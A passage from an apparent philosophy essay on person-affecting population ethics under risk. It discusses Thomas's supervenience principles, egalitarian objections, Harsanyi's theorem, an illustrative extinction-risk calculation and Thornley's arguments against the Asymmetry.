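Someone who cares about fair chances will prefer Toss to Ann wins, since Toss gives Bob a chance. Statewise Supervenience implies that this preference isn't required. On tails, Ann gets 0 under Toss and 10 under Ann wins, while Bob gets 10 under Toss and 0 under Ann wins. Swapping these pairs between Ann and Bob turns Toss into Ann wins and Ann wins into Toss. So, by Statewise Supervenience, if we ought to choose Toss over Ann wins, we ought also to choose Ann wins over Toss. These claims can't both be true, so neither is.

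A familiar objection is that fairness of this kind leads to inconsistency over time. Once the coin has landed in Ann's favour, Bob has no chance left, so fairness seems to require another toss. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Marc Fleurbaey describes this objection and a reply from Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal. They let later decisions depend on the past and count expected utilities only at one relevant time, so we need not toss the coin again. That seems a sensible account of fair lotteries, and the charge of inconsistency does not refute it. In the risky birth, a defender of fair chances can object to the last step, which takes away one child's 90 percent chance of a good life.

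Personwise Supervenience conflicts with concern for equality in the final outcome. Ann and Bob have the same prospects under Shared fate as under Toss, but only Shared fate guarantees that they end up equal. Swapping Bob's pairs between heads and tails turns each option into the other, so under Personwise Supervenience we cannot be required to choose Shared fate.

In that example, equality lowers nobody's expected welfare. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, press the objection in a harder case, where one option has somewhat higher expected value for each person and the other is substantially better for whoever ends up worst off. Their real-life illustration is a decision about mammograms that the US Preventive Services Task Force faced in 2009. Suppose Ann and Bob can each have a welfare of 6 for certain, or we can toss a coin that gives one of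 them 14 and the other 0. The toss gives each an expected welfare of 7. But an egalitarian who knew how the coin would land would choose 6 for both, whichever way it landed. The objection is that not knowing who will lose shouldn't change the decision.

Personwise Supervenience treats this choice like one in which Ann and Bob both get 14 on heads and both get 0 on tails. In the second choice, someone with full information would favour the gamble if the coin lands heads and the safe option if it lands tails, so the argument from full information no longer determines which option to choose. An egalitarian therefore has a principled reason to treat the two choices differently, which is a serious objection to Personwise Supervenience.

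The usual reply, which MichaelStJules also gives, is that rejecting Personwise Supervenience seems paternalistic. If Ann and Bob each ought to maximise their own expected welfare, each would want the toss, and we would be overriding both for the sake of a pattern. This reply should be especially persuasive to people who came to the Asymmetry by thinking about complaints. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) defends a related principle for comparing lotteries in which each possible person has the same chance of existing. It argues that anyone whose basic concern is the interests of individuals should compare options person by person, and that person-affecting theorists can do so here without comparing existence with non-existence.

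In the risky birth, an egalitarian could object to the second step, which replaces a gamble where the ten children all flourish or all suffer with a certainty that one suffers and nine flourish. The egalitarian could then consistently permit the birth and forbid the mixture. But this position is difficult to hold once many people have children. If a hundred couples independently ran the same 10 percent risk, the chance of at least one child having a bad life would exceed 99.99 percent, and most of the others would probably have good lives. An egalitarian who permits each birth on its own would have to explain why the hundred births together are not the kind of mixture they forbid.

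For choices that affect who will exist but not how many, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey argue in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?* for an egalitarian distribution of a combination of final well-being and expected well-being conditional on existence. Rejecting Personwise Supervenience on these grounds does not block every argument for expected total utilitarianism. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) derives that theory for variable populations from a principle that permits the egalitarian choice in Myerson's example. The principle applies only if we can rearrange the states in the same way for everyone who is sure to exist, so we can never use it to move Ann's good luck into a different state from Bob's.

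### Scale and priority

Scale Invariance can also conflict with concern for distribution. Suppose we score an outcome by its total welfare minus the gap between the best-off and worst-off person. Two people at 5 score 10, while one at 10 and one at 1 score 11 − 9 = 2, so the equal outcome is better. With ten copies of each person, the equal outcome scores 100 and the unequal one scores 110 − 9 = 101, so the ranking reverses. An egalitarian who multiplied the gap by the number of people would get the same ranking at every scale. McCarthy and colleagues grant that it is unclear how the value of equality should grow with population size, and therefore whether egalitarians should accept Scale Invariance.

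MichaelStJules takes Scale Invariance to follow from separability, the idea that a comparison should depend only on what differs between the options. He thinks that people who already let a third option affect the comparison of two others would lose little more by giving up separability. But the obvious derivation changes one person's welfare at a time and chains the comparisons together, which requires transitivity. A defender of the Asymmetry cannot rely on that chain and has to find Scale Invariance plausible in its own right. It is plausible to someone who simply weighs interests against each other, since copying everyone the same number of times leaves the balance unchanged.

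The theorem is less of a problem for prioritarians than for egalitarians. In the abstract of his working paper, Thomas describes the principles as compatible with ex post prioritarianism for fixed populations. This view gives extra weight to benefits for people who end up badly off, and under risk it adds up each person's expected weighted welfare. The principles also allow one version of maximin, the rule of making the worst-off person as well off as possible, although MichaelStJules says that they exclude maximin. This version applies maximin to certain outcomes and, under risk, chooses the option whose worst possible result for anyone is best. It requires extreme caution even when only one person's interests are at stake. The principles do exclude a version that finds the worst-off person's welfare in each state and then takes the average, because that version requires choosing Shared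 fate over Toss.

### The link to Harsanyi

The economist John Harsanyi proved a closely related theorem in 1955. He considered a fixed population and assumed that we can compare its members' welfare, that each person's good and the overall good satisfy expected utility theory, and that it does not matter who occupies which position. He also assumed a Pareto principle, on which an option is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else, and two options are equally good overall if they are equally good for each person. It follows that the overall good is expected total utility. Amartya Sen and John Weymark have objected that these premises do not show that Harsanyi's utilities measure welfare in the way classical utilitarians suppose.

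McCarthy and colleagues reach a more general result from weaker assumptions. Under one of their axioms, which is much like Personwise Supervenience, only each person's prospects matter. Under another, which is much like Statewise Supervenience, only the probabilities of different patterns of welfare matter, regardless of who occupies the positions in them. They do not assume the characteristic axioms of expected utility theory, but they do assume that "at least as good as" is transitive. Thomas's principles concern what we ought to choose from a pair of options, so he can avoid assuming even transitivity.

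Reversing the risky-birth argument makes the connection easiest to see. Any certain outcome for a group becomes a gamble for one person, who has an equal chance of being in each member's position. This is another of Harsanyi's devices, which John Rawls named the veil of ignorance. If a single person ought to maximise expected welfare when nobody else's interests are at stake, then a fixed group ought to maximise total welfare.

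MichaelStJules is quite sceptical of treating every trade-off between people as a trade-off within one person's prospects. In Bruers's example, moving from Boost to Sacrifice costs one person 500 and gives a thousand others 1 each. The theorem equates this with a gamble in which one person has a 1 in 1,001 chance of losing 500 and otherwise gains 1. The gamble has an expected gain of about half a unit, and a person might reasonably accept it. Many people would still think that imposing a certain loss on someone to benefit others needs a different justification from a risk that person takes for their own benefit. Anyone who thinks so has to reject at least one of the three principles.

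When the population can change, the veil is harder to interpret, because it is unclear whether the person behind it is certain to exist. McCarthy and colleagues count non-existence as one of the positions the person might occupy. They do not specify how it compares with being alive, and their axioms are compatible with both total and average utilitarianism. Thomas likewise allows non-existence in either half of a pair, and leaves the theory of risk-free choices to determine whether and when a good life counts in favour of creating someone.

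## The complete theory and what it says about extinction

Thomas's principles for risk must be combined with a theory of risk-free choices. In his talk, he used the hard theory that permits mixed addition but forbids costly addition. It is also wide, so it requires us to create better-off people rather than different, worse-off ones.

To compare two options, call the one with at least as many people A and the other B. If A has more contingent people than B, some number of them are in excess, though no particular person belongs to the excess. Thomas then adds up three terms:

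- how much better off the necessary people are in A than in B, in total;
- how much better off A's contingent people are than B's, leaving out the excess;
- the total welfare of the excess people, counted only if it is negative.

Thomas says there is a natural way to divide the welfare of A's contingent people between the excess and the rest. The obvious candidate is to divide it in proportion to their numbers, so that everyone counts as having the group's average welfare. Let N be the necessary people's total welfare, n the number of contingent people, and W their total welfare. On this reconstruction, the balance in favour of A is

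[N(A) − N(B)] + [n(B) × W(A)/n(A) − W(B)] + min{0, [n(A) − n(B)] × W(A)/n(A)}

We ought to choose A if the balance is positive and B if it is negative, and we may choose either if it is zero. The balance is −1 in costly addition, which is Adam's loss, and 0 in mixed addition.

Under risk, Thomas replaces each number and each total with its expected value. This follows from the supervenience principles, which let him combine the people from, say, ten equally likely states into one choice without risk. Every number and total in that choice is ten times its expected value in the original, and dividing the whole balance by ten does not change its sign.

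Dividing welfare proportionally has the awkward consequence that an extra good life can count against an option merely because the option also changes who else is created. Suppose B creates Eve with welfare 10, while A creates Cain with welfare 10 and Abel with welfare 1. The average in A is 5.5, so the second term is 5.5 − 10 = −4.5 and we ought to choose B. But if A created Eve instead of Cain, Eve would be necessary and either option would be permissible. Matching the best lives first would avoid this, but it requires more information than the expected numbers and totals that Thomas uses.

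### An extinction calculation

The numbers in this example are illustrative and not Thomas's. Eight billion people are alive now, each with a lifetime welfare of 10, for a total of 8 × 10¹⁰. Humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving the century. If it does, 10¹⁶ more people will live, with an average welfare of 10. Any policy we adopt will change who they are. One policy, Safety, raises the chance of survival by one in a million. Another, Quality, doesn't change that chance but raises the average welfare of future people by 0.001.

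Safety adds 10¹⁰ future people in expectation, with a total welfare of 10¹¹. They are excess people with good lives on average, so they count for nothing. Average welfare stays the same, so the second term is also zero. Only the benefit to present people remains. Even if a catastrophe would deprive them of all their lifetime welfare, this benefit would be 8 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁻⁶ = 80,000 units, or 0.00001 per person, equivalent to about forty minutes of an eighty-year life. If Safety reduced present people's welfare by more than this, the theory would forbid it. A soft theory could permit it but would not require it.

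Quality creates no excess, because the expected number of future people is 8 × 10¹⁵ with or without it. Its value is therefore 8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.001 = 8 × 10¹², a hundred times the lifetime welfare of everyone now alive.

The table shows how much future people's welfare contributes to the value of each policy, first when it averages 10 and then when it averages −10. The narrow theory in the last column is a simple reconstruction that counts the total welfare of contingent people in each option only if that total is negative.

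| Average future welfare | Policy | Total utilitarianism | Wide, hard theory | Simple narrow theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Safety | 10¹¹ | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Quality | 8 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹² | 0 |
| −10 | Safety | −10¹¹ | −10¹¹ | −10¹¹ |
| −10 | Quality | 8 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹² |

The wide, hard theory differs from total utilitarianism only in the value it assigns to Safety when the future is good. With these numbers, a total utilitarian would also prefer Quality. But if Safety raised the chance of survival by one in a thousand, a total utilitarian would value it at 10¹⁴ and prefer it, while on the wide, hard theory the additional future people would still add nothing to Safety's value.

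A "hard" theory can therefore be extremely demanding. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley imagines that everyone alive could prevent extinction in a century's time, and so make possible 10¹⁷ wonderful lives, by accepting a life barely worth living. Hard views forbid this even when success is certain. Yet the wide, hard theory would require the same sacrifice to bring about Quality, if no smaller sacrifice would work. Under this theory, present people can be required to make such sacrifices to improve the lives of whoever comes later, but not to add good lives.

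If the average is −10, we ought not to adopt Safety, because the harm of 10¹¹ far exceeds the 80,000 units that present people gain. This verdict depends on expected welfare, not on the most likely future. A 99 percent chance of an average of 10 and a 1 percent chance of −1,000, with the same number of people either way, give an expected average of −0.1. So a small chance of a terrible future can make survival count as bad.

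On the narrow theory, Quality has no value for future people if their lives are good on average, because none of them is better off. If their lives are bad on average, Quality has its full value, as in Thomas's example where replacing bad lives with good lives for different people outweighs Adam's loss.

Thomas concludes that many versions of the Asymmetry require sacrifices from the present generation to improve future lives in particular ways. He expects a great many to support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives. The wide theory clearly does, since preventing bad lives raises the average. The simple narrow theory does so only while the total is negative. In a future that is good overall, the good lives already offset the bad ones, so replacing the bad ones adds no value on this theory. Podgorski's subtraction of answers from complaints has the same effect. A narrow theorist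 could count the bad lives separately, but would then have to explain why mixed addition is still permissible.

### Survival or a better future

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) similarly divides the value of an action into two parts, but without assuming the Asymmetry. The first is the change in the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, multiplied by the value of the future if we avoid it. The second is the change in that value, multiplied by the probability of avoiding catastrophe. For a total utilitarian, Safety has only the first kind of value and Quality only the second. The wide, hard theory in effect counts the second part but, when the future is good, counts the first only for its benefit to present people.

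The same article gives the example of a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 percent to 0 but permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5 percent. A total utilitarian should reject it, because expected value would fall from 0.99 to 0.95. If the loss were only 0.5 percent, a total utilitarian should accept it, because expected value would rise from 0.99 to 0.995. On the wide, hard theory, we should still reject it if the loss took the form of lower welfare for about as many people, because the extra chance of survival would not count in its favour.

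All this assumes that we can improve the distant future. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett 2025), an online discussion, Andreas Mogensen worried that changes to values and institutions tend to fade, whereas extinction is permanent. MacAskill replied that the lock-in of some values or institutions this century is quite a bit more likely than human extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely. The disagreement matters for the Asymmetry too, because if the benefits of Quality reached only 1 percent of future people, its value would fall to 8 × 10¹⁰, the same as all present welfare.

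The interests of present people alone can also justify heavy spending on survival. MacAskill points out that the US government values a statistical life at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Other participants doubted that a figure designed for small risks could be extended this far, but even a much lower figure would justify large precautions.

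### Whether the Asymmetry favours extinction

Thomas acknowledges that if mixed addition were wrong, we would have some reason to encourage extinction, because any long future will include some bad lives. Nils Holtug developed this argument in 2004. He imagined the last few people on Earth choosing whether to have children or let the human race end. Among the billions who might follow, a few would surely be miserable. Their misery would count against creating them, while "the happiness of the rest would count for nothing". So the Asymmetry seems to imply that extinction would be better.

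Mogensen (2021) replies that Holtug relies on the Decomposition Principle, which defenders of the Asymmetry have independent reasons to reject because neutrality appears to be greedy. The good lives in Holtug's future may therefore cancel out the misery of the few, even though they do not make the world better. Thomas's theory gives a parallel result about obligation, because the excess counts against survival only if its total welfare is negative. Holtug's argument still works against what Thornley calls very hard views, which never permit us to create good lives if doing so also creates bad ones.

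Greedy neutrality doesn't make survival good, however. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry might value humanity's survival for other reasons, such as the importance of preserving what already exists. But Mogensen argued in a 2023 paper that if neutral additions can cancel benefits, future lives could cancel these goods too. We might then have to conclude that extinction would be no worse than survival, even if every future life were well worth living. His argument makes it hard to defend survival using the value version of the Asymmetry, but a theory of obligation can still require us to protect present people. Mogensen abridged the paper's survey of population theories as a chapter, *Would a World Without Us Be Worse?*, in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025).

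MichaelStJules takes a more pessimistic view than Thomas. He thinks that on asymmetric person-affecting views, human extinction is plausibly either good or not very important compared with other problems, especially if animals count. He accepts that it could also be very bad, but thinks the case for this is weaker once the loss of an enormous number of happy lives no longer counts. He also doubts that increasing humanity's future capacities is reliably good, since people might use them in ways that are bad on these views.

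Whether concern for animals makes human extinction desirable depends partly on how we die out. An engineered pandemic could end factory farming while leaving most wild animals alive, whereas an asteroid would kill many of them too. In a December 2025 interview that Qureshi and Wiblin presented for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Mogensen said that our treatment of animals might also improve. He still suspected that extinction would be very bad, but thought arguments about suffering should make us less certain.

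One of those arguments could revive Holtug's conclusion. Some philosophers hold that a sufficiently terrible life makes the world worse no matter how many wonderful lives accompany it. Mogensen suggests that they could avoid favouring extinction by setting the threshold at suffering so extreme that we can be confident nobody will ever experience it. But if the same threshold determines what we may do, Thomas's principles make this solution difficult, because they treat a tiny chance of such a life like the certainty of a few such lives in a much larger population. It is therefore not enough to be confident that nobody will live such a life.

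### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley thinks we should reject the permission not to create happy people altogether. Writing as EJT in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (EJT 2024), he presents an argument from Tomi Francis about value:

| Outcome | 100 existing people | 10 billion possible people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 each | – |
| B | 41 each | 41 each |
| C | 40 each | 100 each |

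B seems better than A, because it benefits the existing people and the people it adds have good lives. C seems better than B, because ten billion people gain 59 each while a hundred lose 1 each. If betterness is transitive, C is better than A, even though C differs from A only by adding happy people. Thomas's theory of obligation avoids this conclusion by accepting intransitivity. It requires choosing B over A and C over B, but permits choosing either A or C.

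Thornley therefore gives a separate argument against views about obligation. Suppose we can create Amy at 1 or Bobby at 100. A narrow view permits either, while a wide view requires us to create Bobby. Now add a third option, in a case Thornley calls Expanded Non-Identity:

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | – |
| Bobby alone | – | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

If a narrow view still permits us to create Amy alone, it lets us give her a life at 1 when we could have given her a life at 10, added another good life and had perfect equality. If it permits us to create both, it lets us reduce Bobby from 100 to 10 to create Amy with a mediocre life. The only alternative is to require us to create Bobby alone. But then adding the option of creating both makes it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before, even though it would be wrong to choose the added option.

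Podgorski's covering rule leads to the second of these results. Both defeats Amy alone by 9. Bobby alone defeats Both by 80, because Bobby loses 90 under Both and Amy's good life offsets 10 of his complaint. But Bobby alone does not defeat Amy alone, so it doesn't cover Both. The rule therefore permits Both and Bobby alone. A complaint theorist might do better to accept that Bobby alone is the only permissible option. The new option does change something for Amy, since she could now have had 10, but it is strange for her to complain that we failed to do something wrong. The problem also doesn't depend on treating Amy and Bobby as if they already existed, since we could describe the options as using one pair of gametes, another pair, or both.

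A wide view avoids this trilemma but has trouble when we make two choices in succession. In Two-Shot Non-Identity, we first decide whether to create Amy at welfare level 1, and later whether to create Bobby at welfare level 100. A wide view that accepts the Asymmetry permits either option in each choice considered on its own. Yet if we create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, the result is the same as choosing Amy over Bobby in a single choice, which the view forbids.

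Suppose that pulling a left lever creates Amy and pulling a right lever prevents Bobby from existing. If a wide view permits pulling both levers one after the other, it must forbid pulling both when they are tied together. If it forbids pulling both whether or not they are tied, what we may do depends on the past. Someone who once declined to have a child with wellbeing 101 would not be permitted to have a different child with wellbeing 100 now, although that child's life would be wonderful.

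Thornley shows that every wide view faces this problem. Pulling both levers is wrong when they are tied together. If tying them makes no moral difference, it is also wrong to pull the right lever after pulling the left. If past choices make no moral difference either, it is wrong to pull the right lever even if we never created Amy. We would then have a duty to create Bobby, which contradicts the Asymmetry.

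The best reply is probably to assess whole plans when we can foresee both choices. Thomas's formula then counts only one of the four plans as worse than another. That plan is to create only Amy, which is worse by 99 than creating only Bobby. This explains why tying the levers together makes no difference to someone who foresees both choices. But assessing plans makes the later choice depend on the earlier one. Past promises also affect what we ought to do, but they matter to the people who received them, whereas Bobby has no interest in whether we created Amy. Governments would also face a practical difficulty, since they might need to know which happier populations their predecessors had declined to create.

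Lukas Gloor, commenting on the post, rejects the demand for a complete theory of what is best for possible people. He thinks we can care mainly about people who exist or are sure to exist, and owe possible people only minimal consideration. On his view, for example, we should not create an unhappy child if we could have a happier one instead with almost no sacrifice. This resembles ordinary thinking about parenthood, and he would let foresight affect the verdict in the two-choice case. His position is reasonable for individuals, but it does not provide what Thomas is aiming for, a theory precise enough to use in an economic model.

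Thornley concludes that we should spend more on reducing extinction risk if person-affecting views are false. How much more depends on what replaces them. *A Fission Problem* compares two donations of $4,500. One would save a child from malaria, giving them about 70 more years of good life. The other would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by 10⁻¹⁶, and survival would lead to 10¹⁷ good lives of about 70 years each. The expected gain from the second donation is therefore ten lives, or 700 years. Someone who maximises expected total welfare should make the second donation, but Thornley grants that rejecting person-affecting views does not by itself commit us to it.
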